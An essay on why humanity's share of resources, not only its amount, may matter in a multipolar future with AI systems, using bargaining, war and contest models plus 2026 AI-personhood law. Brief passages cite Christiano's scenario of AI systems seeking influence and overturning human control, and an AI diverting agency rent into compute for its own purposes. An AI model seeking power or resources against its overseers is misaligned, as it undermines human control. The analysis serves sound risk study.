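# Relative Resource Share as Bargaining Power and Security in a Future with Many AI Powers

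## What does it mean to say that humanity's share matters, and not only how much it has?

Relative resource share is the fraction of all resources that one party controls, not the amount. The distinction has become important in writing on artificial intelligence because advanced AI could make the economy grow enormously while AI systems come to control most of it. Humans would then be richer than ever but hold a very small share of the total. Some writers think this small share would be a problem even for people who do not care how they compare with anyone else.

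Suppose that humans hold 90 of the 100 units of resources in existence, and AI systems hold the other 10. After rapid growth, there are 20,000 units, of which humans hold 200. Human holdings have more than doubled, but the human share has fallen from 90% to 1%. The example is crude, since its units lump together land, energy, factories, computer chips, money and weapons, and "humans" lumps together billions of people who have never pooled what they own. But it still raises the question of whether someone who cares only about how much humans have should mind the change.

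Such a person has absolute values, meaning that what she wants depends only on how much she, or humanity, has or achieves, not on how that compares with what others have. A parent who wants her children fed and housed has absolute values in this respect, and so does a philanthropist who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible. At first glance, both should welcome the change, since 200 is more than 90.

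Humans now have 110 units more than they had in the past, but 17,800 fewer than they would have had if they had kept their 90% share through the same growth. Someone with absolute values can regret that shortfall without caring about share, because it is a shortfall in amount, and some of the worry about humanity's shrinking share is probably of this more ordinary kind. To isolate share, we have to hold the amount fixed. Suppose humans have 200 units in each of two worlds. In the first, everybody else together holds about 22 units, so the human share is still 90%. In the second, everybody else holds 19,800. A person with absolute values has a reason to prefer the first world only if the other parties' 19,800 units will affect what becomes of the humans' 200.

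The instrumental case is that share matters as a means, because it affects bargaining, defence and influence. Intrinsic positional value is the value a person places on relative standing for its own sake, as a runner may want to come first and not merely to run fast. Surveys have tried to measure how common such preferences are. If there were a perfect guarantee that the 200 units would stay in human hands and still buy everything they buy now, whatever the other parties did, there would be no instrumental reason to prefer the world with the 90% share. Anyone who still preferred it would hold an intrinsic positional value.

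Some absolute values are also satiable, which means that a limited amount of resources nearly fulfils them. The parent's wish is satiable, because past a certain point more units do very little for her children. The philanthropist's is not, because more resources always allow more happy lives. If a small share makes holdings less secure, the parent has more reason than the philanthropist to object to it, even though 200 units are plenty for her. Suppose the original 90 units were perfectly safe, and the 200 came with some chance of losing everything. If the philanthropist's values rise in proportion to the amount, she should accept the change at any risk of ruin up to 55%, because a 45% chance of 200 units is worth as much to her as a certain 90. Now suppose every 10 units close half of the parent's remaining distance to complete satisfaction. At 90 units she is already 99.8% satisfied, so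 she should refuse the change at any risk above about 0.2%. The exact figures mean little, because the 90 units would not really have been perfectly safe and a loss need not be total. But satiable values make a person care less about getting more and much more about keeping what she has.

All of this assumes a multipolar future, in which several actors (states, firms, AI systems) hold substantial power and none can dictate to the rest. For example, a world with two large states, three rival AI companies and many AI agents trading on their own account would be multipolar. If a single government or AI system controlled nearly everything, humans would have no rival power to play off against it and little to bargain with, and the ruler would decide how much of their 1% they kept.

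### Christiano's remark and a footnote to it

One clear statement of this question in the AI literature came out of a dispute over whether economics supports a particular fear about AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which machine learning systems become increasingly good at pursuing whatever people can measure, and in which training also produces systems that seek influence for themselves and may eventually cause a sudden breakdown of human control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit what economists know about agents, meaning people or firms paid to act on someone else's behalf. An agent whose employer cannot fully monitor it usually manages to get more than the least it would have worked for, and economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that these rents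 would grow until humans were catastrophically worse off, and he found nothing in the economic literature on agents to support rents of that size.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needed enormous rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough, because they make AI systems collectively richer, and humans, until then the only superpower, acquire a competitor. Christiano granted that the availability of AI probably still increases humans' absolute wealth. Without conflict, he said, humans are worse off only relative to AI systems, or relative to those humans who can use AI effectively. He compared the situation to the rise of China. If one leaves out the possibility of conflict, he said, "a rising China makes Americans better off in absolute terms". He still considered the change a problem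 because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future", and not only about short-term wealth.

This remark describes two separate losses. Conflict, whether a war or a race for scarce resources, could leave humans with fewer resources than they started with, which matters to anyone who cares about how much humanity has in absolute terms. The subtler loss is a smaller share of influence, which could happen even in peace. Neither loss is an agency rent, and Carlier and Davidson think this is why economists have written so little about them. In their example, an agent spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer, who is much worse off even though the wages may have been normal.

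The comparison with China supports the first loss better than the second. An American can gain from trade with a richer China every year for decades and still end up worse off in the year a war starts. The comparison is a weaker guide to the size of the danger, because the United States and China each have an army, a territory and a government, and the American share of the world's resources has not dropped from 90% to 1%. Humans might be in a much worse position relative to AI systems than one great power is relative to another, or in a better one if people keep owning and directing most of those systems.

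Carlier and Davidson were unsure about the second loss. In a footnote, they write that it is not totally clear to them why people should care about their fraction of influence over the future and not about their total influence. They suggest the reason is probably that the fraction affects the total, because influence is zero-sum and resources are finite.

The suggestion is right about anything in fixed supply. The amount a party holds is its share multiplied by the total. If the total grows two-hundredfold, as in the example, the amount can rise even though the share collapses, but once the total stops growing, the amount falls as fast as the share. In voting, the share matters even when the total grows. A party with 90 of 100 votes can carry every motion that needs a majority, but with 200 of 20,000 it can carry none on its own, even though it has more votes. If the long-run future contains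 decisions of this kind, such as who settles a region of space or which rules bind everyone, a person with purely absolute values has reason to want a larger fraction. Her reason is still instrumental, because she wants the fraction for what the decisions will bring her.

Influence may not always be zero-sum. Suppose humans care mostly about what happens on Earth, and AI systems care mostly about energy and raw materials elsewhere. Each side could then concede what matters little to it, and both could get nearly everything they want. The footnote's answer is strongest where the parties want the same things, or where one side's values are insatiable and apply everywhere. The philanthropist who wants as many happy lives as possible has values of this second kind. The parent could be content with a small share, as long as she could keep it.

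The instrumental case therefore has three parts. First, a party tends to get better terms in bargaining if it can do well without a deal or make refusal worse for the other side, and resources help with both. Second, a party's ability to defend what it has depends partly on what others could use against it, so a fixed stock of 200 units may protect its owner from a rival with 22 and fail against one with 19,800. Third, the parties with most of the resources may decide which values shape the future. How far an early share carries over into later influence depends, among other things, on whether the strategy-stealing assumption holds, which is roughly the assumption that humans can match any AI strategy for gaining influence with a similarly sized effort of their own.

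### What AI systems can own in late 2026

The example gives AI systems 10 units at the start and 19,800 at the end, but under present American law both figures would be zero. AI systems are not legal persons in the United States and have no rights of their own, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), so they cannot own property. An AI agent may operate an account, but the money in it belongs to a person or an organisation.

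Four states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have also banned AI personhood by statute. The bans have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. On AI Frontiers' reading, they mainly stop judges from recognising such rights in future cases. Legislators elsewhere have drafted more detailed prohibitions that are not law. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reports on a Missouri bill that would bar AI from holding title to any property, including real estate, intellectual property and digital assets.

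Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call this situation unstable. They oppose personhood for AI, and they cite a draft Delaware law as an example of how it might arrive indirectly. Most large American companies have their legal home in Delaware, and the law would create a new kind of company there, the "Artificial Intelligence Company". According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an AI agent would manage the company and direct it to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The company would need no board, executives or employees, but it would need a "member", a human or another company, to provide the capital and have roughly the role of a shareholder. The scheme would begin as a 30-month supervised experiment. At the end of November 2026 the law was still a draft, waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

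Accounts of the draft differ on who the new legal person would be. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, the AI agent would have a type of legal personhood, including the ability to own assets. In Fasken's more detailed description, the property would belong to the company, which would be owned by its member. If that is correct, humans would still own the property through the company wherever the member is a human or a human-owned firm, and the AI agent would have day-to-day control.

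A plan in Argentina could go further and take some resources out of humanity's share altogether. President Javier Milei announced a kind of company that AI would own and operate, and that could have human shareholders but would not need any, according to Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*. The bill that his government sent to the Senate is more conventional in one respect, because the company would hold the rights, duties and assets, and the AI program would not become a legal person, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* points out. In August 2026 the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate said that the bloc would seek changes to require humans who answer for each company. The bill was still in committee in late September, according to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear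 un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*.

So the transfer of ownership from humans to AI systems in the example has not happened yet, and legislatures could still prevent it or speed it up. But share depends on control, and AI systems could gain control of resources without legally owning them. Carlier and Davidson expect that AI systems will probably not receive wages, but they note that a system could take its agency rent as extra computing power and use it for its own purposes. AI Frontiers likewise concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth or political power without any legal status. Christiano's aside about humans who can use AI effectively is also relevant, because most people's share could shrink without any change in the law if a few owners of AI systems grow very rich.

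## Why would someone who wants only absolute gains care who is stronger?

The first instrumental reason to care about strength is that it gets a party better terms. Those terms depend on each side's disagreement point, which is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. A worker with another job offer can ask for more pay, and an employer with fifty applicants can offer less.

The mathematician John Nash worked out the standard theory in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He looked for the deal that two rational parties should reach when both prefer some deal to none, and he required four things of it. The deal should leave no gain unused. Parties in identical positions should do equally well. Changing the scale on which we express a party's satisfaction should make no difference. And striking out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change what they choose. Nash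 proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. If a deal is worth u_A to one party and u_B to the other, and their disagreement points are worth d_A and d_B, they choose the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

When parties divide something like money, and each values every additional unit as much as the last, each gets what it would have without a deal (its disagreement point) plus an equal share of the rest.

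A landowner and a builder can earn 100 units together. Alone, the landowner would earn 40 and the builder 10. Working together therefore adds 50 units, which Nash's rule splits equally, so the landowner gets 65 and the builder gets 35. If the landowner then receives an outside offer worth 60, working together adds only 30 units, and the landowner gets 75 and the builder 25. The builder loses 10 units even though she could still earn the same amount alone.

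He could also gain by making her alternative worse. Suppose he has no outside offer but threatens to do damage that would take 5 units from him and leave her 10 units in debt. If she believes the threat, their disagreement points are 35 and −10, and he gets 72.5 units without having to carry it out, 7.5 more than he would get without the threat. But she may not believe him, because if talks broke down, he would lose 5 units by doing the damage and gain nothing. When Nash extended his theory to threats in 1953, he assumed that the parties could bind themselves to carry them out.

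The threat also makes the disagreement point different from the no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have if the other did not exist. The builder's no-interaction baseline is 10 units, but her disagreement point with a hostile landowner is −10. A party that wants only to be left alone can still do badly in a bargain if the other side can hurt it.

Later theorists dropped the condition of equal treatment, so one party could get more than half of what the deal adds. They gave A a weight α between 0 and 1, and maximised (u_A − d_A)^α × (u_B − d_B)^(1−α). If the landowner's weight is 0.8, he gets 80% of the original 50 units and ends up with 80 instead of 65. The weight can stand for anything that affects the bargaining except the disagreement points, such as patience. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the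 one who minds delay less gets the larger piece.

Satiable values are a disadvantage in bargaining. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One values every unit equally. The other's satisfaction rises with the square root of what she gets, so the first few units matter most to her. Nash's bargaining rule gives her 33 units and him 67, because ending up with nothing would be worse for her than for him. Humans who wanted only a modest amount might be easy to satisfy, but this might also make it easy to bargain them down to a smaller share.

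### When the alternative to a deal is war

For the political scientist James Fearon, the central puzzle about war is that wars recur even though they are costly. Two states that can foresee the costs should both want a settlement that avoids them. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that such a settlement always exists under fairly weak assumptions, though many scholars had assumed that sometimes there is none.

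In his model, states A and B are dividing something whose total value is 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A, so A should refuse any peaceful division that gives it less. War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B should refuse any division that gives A more than p + c_B. Both sides prefer any division between these limits, known as the bargaining range, to fighting. The range's width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the avoided war, unless p − c_A is below 0 or p + c_B is above 1.

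In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. They can instead fight a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole amount. War is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus the $20 cost), so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 makes both better off than fighting. The same calculation gives the following results for 100 units when the chances are uneven.

| A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | What A gets in peaceful divisions |
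|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 20 to 40 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 30 | −10 | 30 to 100 |
| 0.3 | 40 | −10 | 30 | 0 to 70 |

From the first row to the second, A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Before the change, A would have accepted no less than 60 units in a peaceful deal, and afterward it can get at most 40. A therefore loses at least 20 units because B became stronger, even though nobody fights in either case and A may not care at all how it compares with B. This makes a long peace poor evidence that power did not matter, since the threat of war may have determined how resources were divided.

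If we take war as the disagreement point and apply Nash's rule, A gets 70 units in the first case and 30 in the second. If A were very skilful or patient, with a bargaining weight of 0.8, it would get 76 and 36. When the losses from war are small, bargaining skill matters much less than power, because skill only decides where in the range the parties end up.

When war costs each side 40 units, the two ranges overlap where A gets between 30 and 70 units. Both sides would accept any division in that overlap whether A's chance of winning is 0.7 or 0.3, so they could keep an even split even if their chances were reversed. How much A gets would depend much less on who is stronger, at least if neither side can credibly threaten a war it would regret.

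Fearon defines the costs in these calculations relative to the value each side places on winning. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, the costs count as large even when the fighting would do little harm. A small holding that a rival barely wants may therefore be fairly safe.

Even a party that is certain to lose a war can keep something. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives a case in which A is certain to win a war over 100 units but would lose 10 units in the fighting. War is then worth only 90 units to A, so B's ability to inflict that loss may let it keep as much as 10 units in a settlement. B is not guaranteed those 10 units, because it would also rather give up everything than fight and lose.

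Since a bargaining range nearly always exists, the model explains peaceful concessions more easily than it explains wars. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), notes that this reasoning draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties bargain efficiently if they have a legal framework for liability, perfect information and no costs of making a deal. States rarely have any of these. In the $100 example, if both sides are certain they will win, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Rational leaders could correct such mistakes by talking, but Fearon argues that a leader who wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate her strength, so her rival has a reason to doubt her. Wars can also result from a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal once it is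 stronger.

A third explanation for war is that some things can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the parties can use payments or lotteries instead. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But he concedes that custom and domestic politics can rule out compromises that are possible in principle. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns.

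Slantchev also drops the assumption that peace costs nothing. Each side may have to keep paying for an army to keep its share of the bargain, and if the spending is large enough, a war that permanently removes the threat could cost less than decades of armed peace. Someone with absolute values would then have another reason to mind a strong rival, because she would have to spend some of her own units guarding the rest.

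### The dispute over relative gains

The total in this model is fixed at 100 units. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) argues on similar grounds that all gains are relative in bargaining between states. When two states divide a dollar, one can do better only if the other does worse. The essay's example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India confirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but it still got less territory than it wanted. The argument works for a border dispute because an agreement doesn't create more territory. But trade and shared technology can increase the total, and scholars of international relations spent much of the 1980s and 1990s debating how states behave when the increase would benefit them unequally.

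Kenneth Waltz was the leading theorist of structural realism, the view that states behave as they do mainly because no authority stands above them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that an insecure state has to ask who will gain more from cooperating, not only whether both will gain. If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other.

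Joseph Grieco turned this idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). If V is a state's own gain and W is its partner's gain, the value that the state places on the deal is

U = V − k(W − V)

where k is its sensitivity to the gap. A state with k = 0 cares only about absolute gains. Grieco thought that k is larger when the partner is an old enemy than when it is a close ally, but that it never falls to zero, because a friend may become an enemy later.

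Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane replied that states mostly pursue absolute gains, which *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) defines as the direct benefits states receive from cooperating. They admitted that cooperation often fails, but blamed the fear of cheating. Both camps used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version that *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* uses, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect, but only 3 if both always cooperate.

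When players meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation can make cooperation rational, provided they expect to go on meeting indefinitely. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Keohane and Lisa Martin argued in 1995 that international institutions help states cooperate by providing information and making commitments more credible.

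The liberal reply deals well with cheating, but less well with Waltz's worry about what a partner might do with gains it made honestly. The 2025 essay also objects that the game offers the same choices in every round. If one player can use its gains to eliminate the other, there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

### Powell's answer: the same preferences under different constraints

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) traced changes in states' behaviour to changes in the constraints they face. He thought that realists and liberals were wrong to centre their disagreement on states' preferences. Realists assumed that states want relative gains, and liberals assumed that they want absolute ones, so each side's conclusions followed largely from its assumption. Powell's approach is similar to the way economists treat firms. They assume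 that a monopolist and a small firm in a crowded market both want profit, and they explain the difference in their prices by the difference in their markets.

States in Powell's model want as much as possible for themselves and do not care what others have. They first choose how far to cooperate, and their gains may be unequal. They can then use force, and the earlier gains affect who would win. Before cooperating, a state therefore has to consider what its partner could later do with the gains from the deal, whether the partner would gain more by using force than it would lose by fighting, and how much of its own gain would then be left.

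In a simplified example with invented numbers, states A and B each have 100 units and an even chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything. A has to decide whether to sign a trade deal that would raise its holdings to 110 and B's to 130. The deal would also give B technology with military uses, raising B's chance of winning to 65%.

Suppose first that a war would cost each side 5 units. Without the deal, each side can expect 95 units from a war, so neither has a reason to attack and A keeps its 100. With the deal, B can expect 151 units from a war (65% of the total of 240, minus 5). B has only 130, so it can credibly demand another 21 from A. If A gives up just enough to prevent an attack, it has 89 units left. The deal leaves A worse off in absolute terms, so A should refuse it.

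Now suppose each side would lose 30 units in a war. After the deal, war is worth only 126 units to B, which already has 130, so B has no credible threat and A can sign and keep its 110. A's values and the terms of the deal are the same as before, and only the losses from war have changed.

An observer who used Grieco's formula to explain these decisions would misunderstand A's motives. A's direct gain is 10 units and B's is 30. If war costs 5 units, the deal leaves A 11 units worse off after B's demand, the same value a state with k = 1.05 would give it. If war costs 16 units, A ends up where it started, and the formula gives k = 0.5. If war costs 26 units or more, A seems to have no interest in relative gains. A cares only about its own units in every case, and when it appears to care about relative standing, it is calculating what B could take from it.

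On this view, a theory should explain a state's concern for relative gains by how secure its position is. Powell argued in 1994 that scholars had been treating this concern as a cause when it is an effect. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) restates the central point. States that value only absolute gains will act as if they valued relative ones if they can turn an advantage today into military force tomorrow and the losses from using force are low enough.

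This is the clearest support for the instrumental case, but it also shows the limits of that case. A person with absolute values should turn down a deal that gives a rival more than it gives her only if the rival could use the difference against her and would benefit from doing so. If B's extra 20 units were seaside hotels, or if B would lose more in a war than it could hope to win, she should take the 10 units. Duncan Snidal, another participant in the dispute, argues that the number of states also affects how much such gaps matter.

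One objection to the example is that the two states could rewrite the deal. If each received 120 units and access to the same technology, their chances of winning might stay even, and both would be better off than without trade. Fears about relative gains should then often lead states to divide the gains differently, and more rarely to refuse the deal. This seems right when the parties can transfer the gains. Redividing them is harder when B's advantage is knowledge it cannot give back or a position it cannot share. B could promise not to use its advantage, but A would have to rely on that promise just when B had the most to gain by breaking it.

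In an exchange with his critics Powell and Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignores other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). One of these is probably leverage that doesn't depend on the threat of war. A state that relies on a partner's market or technology can end up with a worse deal, even if both sides know they will never fight, because the partner can threaten to withhold what it needs. So when war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, a party that wants only absolute gains has one less reason to care who is stronger, but it may still have others.

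### Rich but weak

Relative strength also affects the risk that bargaining fails. Some theorists had long argued that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Others thought peace is safest when one side is clearly dominant, because the weak side would be foolish to fight and the strong side does not need to. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that a weaker state is more likely to accept any particular demand, but its rival will also demand more of it.

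Powell built a model in which two states take turns proposing how to redraw a border, and either can attack instead of replying. The existing border matters as much as the balance of power. A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept the existing border, and at most one state can be dissatisfied at a time. If both states know each other's costs of fighting, they never fight. When both are satisfied, the border stays where it is. When one is dissatisfied, the other gives it just enough territory to make accepting as good as fighting.

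Suppose one party holds 80 of 100 units but has only a 30% chance of winning a war against a rival that holds the other 20. If the rival would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, it can expect 60 from a war (70% of 100, minus 10), so the rich party has to give up 40 units to prevent one and keeps 40. For each additional unit the rival would lose by fighting, the rich party can keep one more. If the rival would lose 50 or more, it has nothing to gain from war, and the rich party keeps all 80 even though it would probably lose a war.

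Nash's rule with war as the disagreement point would instead give the rich party only 30 units, if war cost both sides the same amount. In Powell's model, things usually stay as they are if the parties reach no new deal, and war matters only when someone would choose it. A weak party should therefore care a great deal about whether its rival is already better off than a war would leave that rival. The weak party can sometimes keep far more than its strength would suggest.

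The rich party is in more danger when it does not know what war would cost its rival. Suppose war would cost the rich party 20 units and, as far as it knows, could cost its rival anything from 0 to 100 units with equal probability. It could rule out war by offering the rival 70 units and keeping 30. If it offers only 30, the rival has a 60% chance of accepting, which leaves the rich party with 70. The rival has a 40% chance of attacking, and the rich party can then expect 10 units, which is 30 minus the 20 that war costs it. On average, this comes to 46 units, and no other offer does better. A perfectly rational party with a lot to lose should therefore accept a 40% risk of war here, because ruling out war would mean giving the rival 40 more units.

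When both states are uncertain about each other's costs in this way, Powell derives the probability of war from the gap, g, between a state's probability of winning and the share of territory it already holds. The probability of war is g − g² for gaps up to 0.5 and 25% for larger gaps. It is 0 when there is no gap, 9% for a gap of 0.1, and 21% for a gap of 0.3. The 25% ceiling depends on Powell's assumption about costs, so it is not a forecast. More generally, for any states that do not seek risk for its own sake, the risk of war is lowest when the division of territory matches the division of power.

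The result depends partly on how the parties bargain. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must either accept the loss or fight. The probability of war in that model does not depend on the balance of power. The historical evidence does not settle the question. Some studies that Powell cites found that an even balance of power was more peaceful, others found that dominance by one side was, and one found that the answer differed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He suggests that the studies may disagree because they did not control for who already held what, but he could not offer a good way to measure how satisfied each state was with its holdings.

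If Powell is right, a small share is not dangerous in itself. If humans had 1% of all resources and a 1% chance of winning a conflict, there would be no gap between the two, and so no risk of war on this account. Even if there were a gap, war might not be worthwhile. In the earlier example, humans hold 200 of 20,000 units. If their rivals were certain to win, they would gain 200 units by taking everything humans have, so a war would not be worth starting if they expected to lose more than 200 units fighting it. That is only 1% of the total, so the losses may fairly easily exceed it, although a much stronger attacker might also win while losing very little.

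Humans would be more exposed if they still owned 90% of everything but AI systems acting together could probably defeat them. They would hold far more than they could defend, which would give their rivals a reason to demand a new division. Humans might also be tempted to concede too little, as the rich party in the example was, because full safety would require giving up so much. Even after large concessions, though, they might still have more resources than a 1% share would give them.

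Powell's model leaves out a further danger for a party in this position, because it holds the balance of power fixed whatever deal is made. If the weak party hands over land, factories or computing power to keep the peace, its rival could become even stronger and then ask for more.

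## When does a larger share make an actor safer?

Powell's model takes each side's chance of winning a war as given. To see how that chance depends on resources, we need a contest success function, which is a formula that turns the resources each side commits to a conflict into its probability of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known one to study competition for political favours. If a side has a share s of all the resources that two sides commit, its chance of winning is

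s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m)

The decisiveness exponent, m, determines how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989) writes the same formula using ratios: the ratio of the two sides' chances of winning equals the ratio of their resources raised to the power m. A side with nine times its rival's resources is three times as likely to win as its rival when m is 0.5, nine times as likely when m is 1, and 81 times as likely when m is 2.

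| Share of committed resources | Chance of winning if m = 0.5 | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% |

In the running example, human holdings rise from 90 units out of 100 to 200 out of 20,000. Suppose humans and AI systems fight with everything they have, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys nothing. If m is 1, a fight would leave humans with an average of 90 units before the change (a 90% chance of 100) and 200 units after it (a 1% chance of 20,000). Both averages equal what humans already hold, as they would for any share and any total. So a falling share does not hurt a risk-neutral party, meaning one that cares only about the average result of a gamble.

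If m is 2, humans can expect about 98.8 units from a fight before the change and only about 2 after it, although their holdings have more than doubled. In this example, growth makes up for the smaller share in a fight only if m is below about 1.17, which is only slightly above the proportional case (m = 1). If m is 0.5, however, the expected result rises from 75 units to more than 1,800, because a party with 1% of the resources wins about one fight in eleven.

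These averages are the right measure for the philanthropist, who values every unit equally, but not for the parent, who is almost completely satisfied by 200 units. A 1% chance of 20,000 units would leave her with nothing 99 times out of 100, and she would have little use for most of the prize if she won. She cares about her chance of winning, which in this formula depends on her share and not on the amount she holds. She therefore has reason to mind a falling share even if m is 1.

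The parent's satiable values already put her at a disadvantage in bargaining, and a smaller share makes this worse. When m is 1 and she holds 90 of 100 units, she should fight rather than accept fewer than about 33. When she holds 200 of 20,000, she should accept as little as 0.15 units to avoid a fight, whereas the philanthropist would still hold out for 200. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) state the general principle in *Causes of War* that if each additional unit is worth less to a party than the last, a guaranteed share p is better than paying for a war that gives it a probability p of winning everything.

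Nobody has measured m for a conflict between humans and AI systems, and it would probably be different for a cyberattack, a blockade and a lawsuit. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations of battle in 1916 in which the larger force always wins, after an adjustment for how well each side fights. Hirshleifer treats this as the limit of the formula as m goes to infinity. In that limit, if both sides fought equally well, a fall in the human share from 90% to 51% would not reduce humans' chance of winning, a fall from 51% to 49% would turn certain victory into certain defeat, and any further fall would make no difference.

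Real battles may partly follow this pattern, though less sharply. In the military analyst Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which Hirshleifer cites, additional force generally helped most when the two sides were nearly equal. Dupuy attributed the small departure from exact equality to the greater effectiveness of German units. If conflicts with AI systems worked similarly, a change in the human share would matter most while neither side was far ahead. By the time humans had 2%, their chance of winning would already be so low that losing more of their share would barely reduce it, although they could still have a lot to lose in other ways.

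### When the gap matters more than the share

Tullock's formula has an odd implication: a side that commits nothing to a conflict loses everything, however little its rival commits. Hirshleifer points out that a country which surrenders often keeps something, because the victor has to find and extract whatever it wants. He proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' commitments, C₁ and C₂:

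p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k determines how much each unit of difference matters, and p₁ can be a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it. Hirshleifer expects the original formula to fit a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. The alternative fits better if there are places to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted.

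In one of his examples, k is 0.04, and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units and gets 93.3% of it. The other side does best to commit nothing, and still gets 6.7%. A party with few resources might also concede most of a disputed prize and keep a small part that its rival does not find worth pursuing.

Peace is also easier to sustain in this model than in Tullock's. In Tullock's formula, if neither side commits anything and they split the prize evenly, a single unit committed to fighting raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so at least one side will always want to arm. In the alternative model with k at 0.04, the first unit raises the chance by only about one percentage point. If the prize is worth 100 units, committing that first unit adds about one unit to a side's expected winnings, so arming brings almost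 no net gain and both sides can stay disarmed.

But under the alternative, a party can become less safe as both sides grow, even if its share stays constant. Suppose one side has 45 units and the other has 55. With k at 0.04, the smaller side has a 40% chance of winning. If both sides grow two-hundredfold, it has 9,000 units against 11,000 and practically no chance, even though its share is still 45%. A refuge that holds out against 66 units may also be useless against 19,800. Keeping k constant while the economy changes that much might be wrong, since each unit could matter less in a fight as units become more plentiful. Still, a party cannot assume that holding its share constant is enough to keep it safe.

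### The balance of offence and defence

Defenders often have an advantage that their share of resources doesn't reflect. The offence-defence balance is roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defending. One common measure is how much an attacker has to spend to defeat each dollar of defence. If the attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the balance is 3 to 1.

We can add such an advantage to Tullock's formula by counting each unit of the defender's resources three times. If m is 2, this raises the chance of winning from 1.2% to 10% for a defender with 10% of the resources. A defender with 1% of the resources still has less than a 0.1% chance, so the advantage helps a moderately weak party much more than a very weak one.

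The balance may change as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growth often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and illustrate it with a simplified ground invasion. The front has ten places where an attacker could break through, and each side can usefully put at most one unit of force at any place. It takes two attacking units to overcome each defending unit. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

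If each side has one unit, the defender can put only a tenth of a unit at each place. The attacker sends its whole unit to one of them, and 0.8 units get through. If each side has three units, 1.2 get through. If each has five, the defender can put half a unit at every place. That is enough to stop one unit, the most the attacker can fit there, so nothing gets through. The two sides are equal in all three cases, so the outcome changes only because both forces grow.

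In the same model, a defender with five units can stop an attacker with five units or 5,000, because the attacker has no room to use the rest. The defender's safety then depends on how much it has, not on its share. Humans whose holdings grew from 90 units to 200 could therefore become safer even as their share fell sharply, if the added units let them close the last gaps in their defences.

This result depends on the attacker having only one chance. A rival with 5,000 units could keep attacking with fresh forces until it wore the defender down, unless the defender could replace its losses just as quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out reinforcements and repeated attacks. They suspect that including these would not usually change the pattern as both sides grow, but they have not explored this in depth. Even if a defender with a tiny share can defeat any single attack, its main problem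 may be outlasting a series of them.

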